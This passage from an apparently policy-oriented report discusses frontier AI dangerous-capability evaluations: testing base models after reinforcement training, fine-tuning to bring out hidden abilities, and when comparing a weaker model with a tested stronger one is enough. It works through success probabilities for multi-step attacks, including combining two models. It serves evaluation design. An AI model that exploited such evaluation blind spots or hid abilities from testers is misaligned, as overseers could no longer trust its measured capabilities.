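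A tester should therefore run the base model on the same task, with the same tools and number of attempts, and, if time allows, do the same with versions saved during training. The report should give success rates with upper limits rather than say the model "cannot" do the task. The number of attempts should reflect how many a malicious user could make and check. If a program can recognise a working attack, the user can have the model try thousands of times. If each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work, the user might manage only five, and a 1% success rate would give about a 5% chance of at least one success.

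The tester should also find out whether the trained model has lost the solution or only stopped using it. One way is to fine-tune it on the base model's solutions to harmless tasks of the same kind and then repeat the hazardous test. METR's sample policy and the EU Code already call for fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. The Code requires testers to at least match what relevant malicious users could achieve.

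The RLVR studies that found these reversals tested models on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles, so they do not show how often reversals happen on hazardous tasks. But running a base model that the developer already has takes few resources compared with the rest of a safety evaluation.

### When an approximate ordering is enough

The main defence of comparison rules is that full tests take a lot of time and many people. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that tested ten variants of a model one after another would need at least 200 business days, most of a working year. Studies of whether a model helps novices also require volunteers and experts. Testing weak models leaves evaluators less time for the strongest ones, where new dangers are most likely to appear. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk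 published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the "safer models" clause as one of the provisions that focus the Code on frontier models.

Comparison rules can also work when the weaker model outperforms the stronger one on some tasks. Those exceptions are a problem only if they include something hazardous that the weaker model can do reliably enough to be useful. Large harms usually require many steps, and a weaker model that succeeds at one step where the stronger one failed may fail at others.

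The earlier table gives a rough illustration. The weaker model solved 64 of the 80 problems that the stronger one solved, or 80%, and 6 of the 20 that it missed, or 30%. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the stronger model fails three of them. If the steps are independent and the same rates apply, the weaker model completes all ten with a probability of

0.8⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.6%.

If the stronger model fails only one step, the probability rises to 4%. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice that comparisons are less reliable near a dangerous level, where the stronger model may be only one step short.

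Wide margins reduce chance exceptions, as the item response theory calculation shows, but they do not remove differences in what models have learned. For example, Gemma 2 far outscored Gemma 1.1 in mathematics but still failed some problems that Gemma 1.1 had solved. A margin is therefore more convincing when the two models have similar designs and training data, when the benchmarks cover the hazardous skill itself, and when the weaker model's score is low in absolute terms.

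The calculation also assumes that an attacker uses only one model. The Forum mentions that someone might combine models with complementary strengths, though in discussing a different type of assessment. An attacker who has both models and can tell when a step has worked can use the stronger model for the steps it can do and the weaker one for the rest. The chance of completing the attack is then 2.7% with three missing steps and 30% with one. Testing each model separately would not reveal this risk, even if the tests were thorough.
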